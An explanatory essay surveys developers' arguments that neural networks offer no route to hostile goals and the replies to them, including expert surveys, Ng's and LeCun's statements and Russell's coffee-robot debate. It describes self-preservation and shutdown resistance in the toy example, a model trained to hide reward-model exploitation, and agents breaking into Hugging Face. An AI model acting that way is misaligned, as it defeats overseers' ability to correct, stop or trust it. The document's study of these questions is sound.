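# Why many machine-learning developers see no route from neural networks to hostile goals

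## What the claim says, and what would count as a route

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune using examples instead of writing out rules by hand. Neural networks underlie chatbots, image generators and most other products now sold as artificial intelligence. Many of the people who build them hold that nothing in this software leads to hostile goals. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that these developers see no path for the software they write "to turn evil".

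Developers who see no route from neural networks to hostile goals are usually responding to a familiar film plot in which a machine or a network of machines wakes up, turns on its makers and rules over them. Much of the disagreement about their response comes from words with several meanings, especially "connected" and "hostile". The rest comes from how little people can learn from a neural network's source code about what the network will do.

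### How training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Training starts from random weights. For each example, the network produces an output, and the training program scores how wrong it was and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training a large model repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples.

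In *microgpt*, a guide published in February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced the training procedure to 200 lines of Python. His program reads about 32,000 first names and learns to predict each letter from the letters before it, using 4,192 adjustable numbers. The score, which engineers call the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the letter that came next. There are 27 possibilities at each step (26 letters and a marker for the end of a name), so a network that guesses blindly has a loss of −log(1/27), or about 3.3. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss is near 2.37. The probability the network gives to the right letter has then risen from a little under 4 percent to, typically, about 9 percent.

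The adjustments themselves are school calculus. For every number in the network the program works out a gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if that number went up a little. Karpathy illustrates this with the formula L = a × b + a, where a is 2 and b is 3. The gradient for a is b + 1, which is 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. To bring L down, the program therefore lowers a. Training applies the same reasoning to all the numbers at once:

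new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Karpathy's program also smooths the gradients over time, but the principle is the same.

These 200 lines of code contain multiplication, addition, logarithms and a loop. Apart from the instruction to lower the loss, they contain no goal. They also contain no rules about names, yet after training the network has learned that names often begin with a consonant and that "u" tends to follow "q". If the names are replaced with a list of cities or a set of short poems, the same code will produce cities or poems. The network's behavior depends on the 4,192 numbers, which come from the data.

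This matters for one common argument. In insideBIGDATA's *Dispelling the Killer AI Myth* (2016), the data scientist Daniel Gutierrez recalled writing the code that computes gradients and staring at the lines that make it all happen. He could not conceive of those lines jumping the tracks. For a self-driving car to steer into oncoming traffic on purpose, he argued, it would need to write itself a complex new "killer algorithm". His description of the code is right, but the inference from it is weak. A network needs no new algorithm in order to behave differently. It needs different numbers, and different examples or different scores will supply them. The absence of a hostile goal from the source code is about as informative as the absence of the rule about "q" and "u". (None of this is a reason to expect a hostile goal, of course. A program that completes first names is as harmless as it looks.)

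Large models differ from Karpathy's mainly in scale and engineering, with hundreds of billions of numbers in place of thousands, and their makers cannot interpret those numbers either. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that they do not understand how models do most of what they do. They had set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse word by word, without planning. They gave it a line ending in "grab it" and found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the model had begun the next line. When they suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted activity for "green", it ended in "green". These interventions are good evidence of planning, though the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Planning a rhyme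 is harmless, but the people who trained the model had been wrong about how it worked.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The first stage, on a vast collection of text, produces a program that continues documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Karpathy notes that turning a document-completer into a chatbot begins with replacing the documents with curated conversations, while the algorithm stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own responses. A person or another program gives each response a score, called the reward, and the adjustments make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward measures what the model did but not why, so two networks that would behave differently in a new situation can earn identical rewards in training.

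In this debate, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards in varied circumstances, whether or not the system is conscious. A network can have such a goal without any trace of it in the code. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a variant of Claude to exploit the biases of the models that score its answers. The variant tended not to disclose this when asked directly, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity. Because they trained the goal in deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such goals arise by accident.

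### Three meanings of "connected"

In the literal sense, the connections are between units inside one network. Each connection multiplies one unit's output by a weight, and the weights together store whatever the network has learned.

People also use the word for several networks that engineers have joined in one product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and access to the web. In Salon's *Who's afraid of the A.I. wolf?* (2017), the software developer Ben Brown argued that people were working on discrete pieces, such as language-processing algorithms, and that these do not combine to make a thinking machine. That may well be true if "thinking" means conscious awareness, which is how Brown framed it. His argument is less reassuring about what the combined product can do, because a model that could only write text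 can use websites and run commands once someone connects it to a browser and a command line.

A model equipped in that way is an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards an outcome, usually with tools. Often a user states the agent's goal explicitly in ordinary language, so the goal appears in the instructions and not in the program. Agents can also exchange messages, which is the remaining sense of "connected". Engineers decide which agents can communicate, but the models compose the messages while they run, so nobody can learn what the messages will contain by inspecting the software beforehand.

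A claim that connected networks cannot turn hostile may therefore hold for units in a network but not for agents that write to each other. Brown's argument, whatever its merits in 2017, was only about components.

### Three meanings of "hostile"

"Hostile" can mean wanting harm, as a murderer does. It can mean causing harm as a means to, or a side effect of, some other goal, as a company does when it poisons a river to save on waste disposal. It can also mean speaking in a villain's voice, as an actor does.

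"Evil overlord" refers only to a wish to harm or dominate, and most of the developers' denials address only that wish. Brown called it "crazy" to expect a machine with malicious intent. Gutierrez equated the danger with sentience, the ability to feel and experience, and asked his critics to explain how a piece of Python code could become self-aware. These doubts are reasonable, but a system that disables a safeguard because the safeguard slows its task needs neither malice nor feelings. Proving that machines can never be conscious would not rule out that case. University teaching sometimes separates this danger from malice. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides *Will AI Kill Us All?*, for a machine-learning course at the University of Maryland, list "Misaligned Objectives" and "Pure Evil" as separate threats.

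The "overlord" half of the phrase is just as narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that enough disruption could make people lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated payment systems began to fail in ways their operators could not correct, the operators would lose control without anyone taking it from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which doesn't mention motive either. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

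A villain's voice is the easiest of the three to explain. A language model continues documents, and some of the books and web pages in its training text contain villains. A menacing paragraph from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of a goal, because the model may drop the character at the next prompt. The voice still matters, because an agent that continues in the same character may issue commands that take effect, rather than only produce text in a chat window.

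### The candidate routes

A route, in the sense that matters here, is a sequence of steps from ordinary training and use to a system that competently works against people, although nobody asked it to. The last condition leaves out deliberate misuse. When a reader objected to Gutierrez that somebody else might write code in order to cause harm, he answered that this was human interference and a separate matter, which is fair. Four routes remain as candidates:

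- A network can learn a wrong goal in training, because pursuing that goal earned the same good scores as pursuing the intended one.
- A system with an innocent goal can acquire an instrumental goal, which is something it seeks because it helps with the original one, such as staying switched on in order to finish a task.
- A language model can imitate a hostile character and carry the imitation over into its actions.
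- Several agents that exchange messages can arrive at harmful behaviour that no developer planned and that no single agent would have shown alone.

The wrong-goal route has two versions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term goal misspecification for cases where the training objective fails to capture what the designers wanted, so a system that pursues it faithfully does harm. Better objectives would fix that. Goal misgeneralization is harder to fix, because the network learns a goal that looks correct throughout training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the designers' specification is correct.

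*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates a network that becomes incompetent in unfamiliar conditions from one that stays competent and advances the wrong goal. Only the second kind of failure could count as a route to hostile goals. Improving the system affects the two differently. Suppose a program plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions. If it fails because that model is poor, a better one reduces the failures. If its measure of success is systematically off, a better model can make things worse, because the program then plans more skilfully towards the wrong end. Developers see incompetence every day and know that it tends to decrease as systems improve, which may be part of why hostile goals seem remote to them.

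The instrumental route requires more of the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews one influential argument that limits the concern to systems that have advanced capabilities, can make plans and act on them, and have strategic awareness. Karpathy's name generator has none of these, and neither did the image classifiers and recommendation engines most developers shipped in the 2010s.

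### "No known route" and "no route"

In *Why at least one AI expert isn't worried about AI taking over*, Lashinsky (2017) quoted the AI researcher Richard Socher as saying that there was "no credible research path, currently" towards self-conscious algorithms that set their own goals. Lashinsky called this as strong a declaration as a scientist can make, but scientists can sometimes make a stronger one by showing that a feared event cannot happen, as physicists in the 1940s tried to do when they calculated whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Socher's "currently" limits his statement to what researchers knew in 2017, and Ng's remark about paths he does not see likewise describes only what he knows.

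Showing that no route exists would require a result covering every goal a network's weights could come to encode, under any training method and any data that developers might plausibly use. Nobody has such a result, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one while developers cannot explain most of what their existing models do.

Failing to find a route is some evidence that none exists. How strong that evidence is depends on where people looked and whether they would have recognised a route. A learned goal would not appear in the source code, so an engineer who reads the code and finds no malice has only weak evidence. Testing trained models in thousands of unfamiliar situations and seeing only clumsy failures would provide much stronger evidence.

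Expertise can also mislead. A reader of Gutierrez's article, who described himself as a reasonably prominent AI researcher, recalled that the loudest predictions of an end to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, came from lithography engineers, most of whom did not personally see how to solve the next technical problem. This anecdote from an unnamed commenter shows only that experts can make this mistake. Gutierrez replied by asking for the mechanism by which code becomes self-aware. That was a fair challenge to anyone who had claimed that code would become self-aware, but none of the four candidate routes requires self-awareness.

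*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, lists the "no clear path" argument under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". It replies that a lack of understanding doesn't justify neglecting safety research. The reply is sound, but the same ignorance doesn't justify confidence that a catastrophe is coming, and the survey treats scepticism as mistaken thinking from the outset. The two sides differ in what they would have to show to settle the matter. A developer who says there is no route has to rule out every possible route, while a critic needs one trained network that competently pursues a goal nobody meant it to have, and even that would establish only the beginning of a route.

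## What developers say: Andrew Ng's 2015 statement and a survey of 111 AI experts

In 2015, Splinter asked Andrew Ng about warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom built AI systems. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and he was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Speaking for "those of us shipping AI technology", he said he saw no path for "the software we write to turn evil", and he has defended much the same conclusion since. Surveys show that many developers accept parts of his reasoning, but fewer than half accept the part most relevant here, that future systems will have no goals of their own.

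### Ng's premises and how they have fared

Ng allowed that a hostile AI might exist in hundreds or thousands of years, but he compared working on the problem now with working on overpopulation on Mars. A Martian colony may one day be crowded and polluted, but nobody on Earth can do anything useful about it today. In his short piece *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, written for the question site Quora, Ng pointed out that people had not even landed on the planet.

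Ng's comparison rests on four premises: that the AI systems of the day were limited, that intelligence is different from sentience, that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that he did not know how to work productively on something so far away. Each could be true even if the others were false, and some have held up better than others.

Ng was right about the systems of 2015. He wrote on Quora that almost all the value of neural networks came from supervised learning, in which people label each example with the correct answer (such as whether an email is spam), and that the supply of labelled data held the technology back. Language models largely escaped that limit, because in ordinary text the next word already serves as the correct answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* cites a figure from METR,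 an organisation that tests AI models, showing that by April 2026 the best models could complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. Within three weeks, METR added a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos. Current systems still have limits, but anyone whose confidence depends on those limits has to recheck them with every release.

Ng's distinction between intelligence and sentience still looks sound, but it gives his conclusion little support because none of the candidate routes to hostile goals requires sentience. In 2016, insideBIGDATA quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni making a more useful distinction between intelligence and autonomy. He said that people who fear AI assume a smart computer will create its own goals, but that being smart does not imply this. He had a point, but companies have since deliberately added autonomy because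 customers want it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents that answer email, negotiate contracts and make sales calls. The article's concern is that an agent may take dangerous or illegal steps while pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

Ng supported his claim about algorithms with the example of machine translation. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn by a very different method. That conclusion still stands, since language models are also trained on vastly more text than any human reads. But that doesn't mean a machine must learn as people do to perform as well as they do. Machine translation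 has improved a great deal since 2015. Ng may well have been right that the field needed new ideas, and an important one came in 2017, when research on translation produced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported on a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of those polled, 52.4 percent said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66 percent said that AGI exists already or will arrive within five years, so at least 18 percent must hold both opinions. Evidently, people can think a breakthrough is necessary without thinking it is distant. Ng wrote on Quora that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough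 would come, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of hundreds of years.

That estimate was already long compared with those of his colleagues. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Later surveys brought the date closer. Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research project that published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

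These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, the median estimate for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for the other question, although the two sound nearly equivalent. Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts give 2164 as the answer to the occupations question in 2022. Somebody who prefers that wording could say that Ng's peers were not so far from "hundreds of years" that year. The surveys are poor evidence for any particular decade, but under either wording the typical respondent expects the date to come much sooner than the overpopulation of Mars, to which Ng compared the risk.

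The last premise was that nobody could work on the problem productively. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng told a conference he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to be on one. The fact that a problem is far off does not alone show that work on it would be unproductive, since some safeguards take a long time to develop. Ng has also stopped relying on this premise, at least for the systems now in use.

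### Ng's position from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Ng replied on Twitter that he didn't get it, as Capital's *Andrew Ng, co-fondator Google Brain* reported. He named bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentration of power as real risks, but said he was struggling to see how AI could pose a meaningful risk of extinction. He said he would look into the question further and asked his followers for their views.

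By September 2026 he was less patient. In a television interview that NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* summarised, he said the latest warnings had dismayed him and called them a wave of public relations. But he accepted that AI brings risks, including from its cybersecurity capabilities, and said the industry had "practical engineering problems" to solve.

Ng gave his fullest recent statement at a conference in New Delhi on 22 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he called it ridiculous for a business to say that it could wipe out humanity, "because technology just doesn't work that way". He described the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, as a set of engineering problems. He said that engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly either,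 but that they made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and that AI is now going through the same process.

Ng has kept the same conclusion since 2015 but changed his reasons for it. He used to say that the danger was too remote for anyone to work on. Now he says that engineers are working on controlling AI systems and will succeed. He has also gone from saying "maybe hundreds of years from now" to flatly denying that the technology works that way, which is a stronger claim about systems that have become far more capable.

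Aviation is a fair model for many AI failures, but it depends on accidents that leave somebody to investigate them and on causes that investigators can find. The attack on Hugging Face met the first condition. The second is harder to meet with neural networks, because their makers cannot explain most of what the networks do. The comparison also rests on the assumption that every future accident will be small enough to learn from, which people who worry about extinction doubt.

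In New Delhi, Ng also compared AI to a hammer. If a person dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer, and a company should not escape responsibility by saying "my rogue AI did it". This is a sensible rule about liability, but it does not explain why the agents did what they did. A court could hold OpenAI fully responsible for the attack without learning why it happened.

Ng also discounted the warnings because, he said, frightening claims bring companies publicity, persuade investors that their products must be powerful and help to win regulation that shuts out free competitors. Critics of the sceptics have long accused them of self-interest too. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that people whose careers and stock options depend on AI have trouble accepting that it may be unsafe, and he compares them with tobacco companies. Both incentives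 exist, but neither shows who is right about what neural networks can learn. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke about the risks on camera, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

### The practitioner's argument from experience

Daniel Gutierrez, the data scientist who could not imagine his own code going off course, called Ng his old Stanford professor. Much of Gutierrez's January 2016 essay for insideBIGDATA was about who was entitled to an opinion. He wrote that Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and the software entrepreneur Bill Joy were brilliant in their own fields but had no direct experience with machine learning, and that the people who did were not supporting the "Killer AI" idea. He advised worried readers to take Ng's online course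 and promised that once they had learned how neural networks work, their fears would "fade away guaranteed".

The claim that people worry about AI because they don't know how the code works has proved wrong. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did as much as anyone to make neural networks work, both argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. According to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, more than 1,250 AI researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed a letter saying that the world may need the option to slow development and lacks the tools to do so. In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that people could lose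 control of systems that improve themselves, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. All of these people have the familiarity that Gutierrez recommended, though they may still be mistaken.

Gutierrez likened people who fear AI to the small faction that denies climate change, and Yampolskiy makes the same comparison about people who don't fear it. Each side assumes that most informed people agree with it, and a list of famous names is not enough to determine which assumption is correct.

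### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is based on a survey of 111 AI experts, out of 1,090 people invited by email. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also invited around 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts on LinkedIn and the safety researchers at the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 66 percent of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

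The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had taken the statements from the commonest objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The survey defined AGI more demandingly than the Cybernews poll, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Seven of the statements bear on the developers' view:

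| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
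| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The statement about tools comes closest to the view that neural networks offer no route to hostile goals. Thirty-seven percent agreed with it, so the view is common among these experts, but most do not hold it. The overall mean of 3.06 is almost exactly neutral, so most do not firmly reject it either. Industry respondents, who most resemble Ng's "those of us shipping AI technology", leaned furthest towards it. Ng's premise about algorithms had much more support, since only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI.

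The group means depend on very few people. The safety researchers' means are all multiples of one seventh and the industry means are all multiples of one fourteenth, which implies groups of 7 and 14. The published shares by profession also fit a total of 86 people better than 111, probably because some respondents gave up before the end. With groups this small, chance could account for a good deal. On the statement about tools, the answers had a standard deviation of 1.07, so the standard error of the gap between safety researchers and industry is roughly

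1.07 × √(1/7 + 1/14) ≈ 0.50

The gap is 0.93, a little under twice that, so it is at the edge of what chance would produce. The difference between academic and industry experts is well within that range.

The three groups gave similar answers about whether self-preservation drives will emerge, all leaning towards yes, but they split over whether people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Many of the academics and engineers in this sample apparently expect machines to acquire drives that nobody programmed, contrary to the idea that developers see no way for this to happen. They seem not to be especially alarmed, perhaps because they expect an off switch to work or think that advanced AI is a long way off.

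The most widely accepted statement, with 77 percent agreeing, was that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but it does not mention hostile goals. An engineer who fears that criminals will use AI to design a virus could agree with it and still regard every AI as a tool. In the same survey, 42 percent said that AGI is too far away to worry about, so at least 19 percent must have agreed with both statements. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that the pressing danger was evil corporations rather than evil AI.

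### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field found that respondents who agreed with one of the statements about tools, off switches and overstated risks tended to agree with the others, and called this cluster of beliefs the "AI as a controllable tool" view. Respondents who held it were less familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

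A correction is necessary before weighing this. Field's abstract says that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to acquire the same instrumental goals. The results in the paper say something else. There, 21 percent said that they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16 percent must have known a little. So at least 37 percent had heard of it, plus however many of the 63 percent knew the name and nothing more. The concept was unfamiliar to most respondents, but much less obscure than the abstract suggests. (The abstract also gives 78 percent where the table has 77 for concern about catastrophic risks, which is trivial.)

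Familiarity and concern are linked, but only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). Field also reports larger differences, including one based on a small group. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents were familiar with the term, so the 15 percent represents perhaps three or four people.

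The direction of cause is also unclear. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, or people who already worry may read about it. The handful of safety researchers alone could account for much of the correlation, since they know the terms from their work and chose that work because the risks concerned them. Field's most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which is roughly what Gutierrez would have predicted. But this doesn't establish that learning more mathematics makes people worry less, and Field's explanation needs the same caution.

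Only one part of Field's survey, a reading experiment, could have shown that familiarity with safety arguments changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, an essay by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of rapid progress from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article on AI that did not mention extinction and served as the control. They rated the statements before and after reading. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the safety texts should have raised concern more than the control did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not establish that the texts had any significant effect. The test was weak, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text.

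The answers about self-preservation also count against the explanation, because many respondents already found the idea plausible without knowing its name. Most did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but half accepted its best-known prediction.

### What larger surveys of researchers show

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It contacted 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 replies. On the general question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

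None of these questions specifies how AI would cause harm. A researcher who expects a dictator to use AI to subjugate everyone else could give a high number while believing that the software will never have a goal of its own. One item in the survey's list of worries for the next thirty years is closer to the developers' view. Portfolio reports that 46 percent considered powerful AI with badly set goals a matter of substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for false information such as deepfakes. This suggests that researchers are split fairly evenly about wrong goals, much as Field's respondents were about tools.

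Both surveys had response rates of about 10 percent, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Self-selection can change such estimates greatly. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers answering a nearly identical question in 2023 had given a median of 5 percent. AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias in its 2023 survey, and Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have replied more often. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that several versions of the extinction question produced similar answers. This shows that the opinions are stable but not that they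 are accurate, and AI Impacts advises caution about expert estimates of an unprecedented event.

A researcher can give a 10 percent estimate without spending much time worrying about it. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. People can take a remote catastrophe seriously and still put other problems first, as Ng does with job losses.

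The AI Impacts figures also bear on Ng's charge that fear of AI is a marketing device. If it were mainly that, concern should be concentrated among people whose employers gain from it. AI Impacts believes its sample underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list. Even so, half of the respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. They might have absorbed earlier publicity, but they answered in December 2024, nearly two years before the wave of warnings that dismayed Ng.

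## The argument that machines have no drive to dominate: LeCun and Zador against Russell

About half of the experts in Field's survey expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that it would not. Their Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, gives a reason, missing from Ng's remarks, why software would have no wish to rule over people, however intelligent it becomes. When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied that a machine could resist the people in charge of it without any such wish.

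### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence helps achieve a goal but doesn't supply one. Natural selection gave animals their goals by wiring the urge to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our ancestors, who were often violent primates, intelligence was key to social dominance and helped individuals reproduce, so people find it hard to picture intelligence without ambition. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, LeCun and Zador conclude that they have no survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

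LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Male elephants do fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate, and LeCun and Zador infer that this behaviour is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The examples show that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance. The male elephants support the argument less well, though, because they fight when winning benefits them.

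LeCun's critics accept his main premise, that intelligence does not by itself bring a desire for power. Many of them draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that an intelligent agent could have any desires at all. As Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom takes this as a warning against projecting human motives onto machines. The two sides disagree about whether a machine with no survival instinct would therefore make no attempt to survive. An agent can act without an instinct by working out what its task requires, as people do when they feed parking meters.

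### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun repeated the argument after Facebook became Meta. The Decoder reported a post in which he said that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the urge to dominate varies from person to person. He has since left Meta and is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs.

The title of Forlini's interview for Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), states LeCun's current view. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported from the same interview that LeCun blames the recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments developers use to keep agents away from outside systems. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that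 current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He also expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, so that no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and take over.

These claims about competence, containment and pace do not depend on the argument from evolution, because a machine with a strong urge to dominate could still be too stupid to act on it or confined to a secure sandbox. A leak in the sandbox explains how an agent got out, but it does little to explain why the agent's actions led it there.

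In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. If he is right, current agents are poorly equipped to reason about their own off switches, but they may well do harm by accident.

### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the exchange under LeCun's post. In it, Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a simplified world made up of states, actions and rewards, in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off that person. The plan that earns the most reward on average includes pressing the button. The robot has no built-in hatred, emotions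 or survival instinct, and Russell called the result a simple mathematical observation.

LeCun replied that he understood this perfectly well. He thought it relevant only in a fantasy world in which people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He made five points:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
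- Designers would put safeguards into the objective from the start.
- They would also keep a way of adding new terms when the machine behaved badly in a way they had not foreseen.
- Even the most intelligent machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win every time, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

His point about delivered coffee is correct, but it covers only tasks that end. Another commenter had already given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that never ends. The point about adding new terms is the most important of the five and also the most open to objection. A machine that maximizes its present objective has the same sort of reason to prevent a change of objective as to prevent a shutdown, since either would leave the present objective unmet.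 Specialized machines do beat general ones at chess, but general models have displaced many single-purpose programs in language work.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would ever be the best plan. A robot that is less than all-powerful would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the killer coffee robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which works but is hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that pressing the button was the optimal solution to the problem as he had defined it. He added that he also wants to avoid a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off, so Zador's force field example conceded most of Russell's argument.

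### Where the idea came from

Russell was drawing on an older argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should expect an advanced AI to try to survive, acquire resources, improve itself and protect its goals, even if they don't know what those goals are. Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012.

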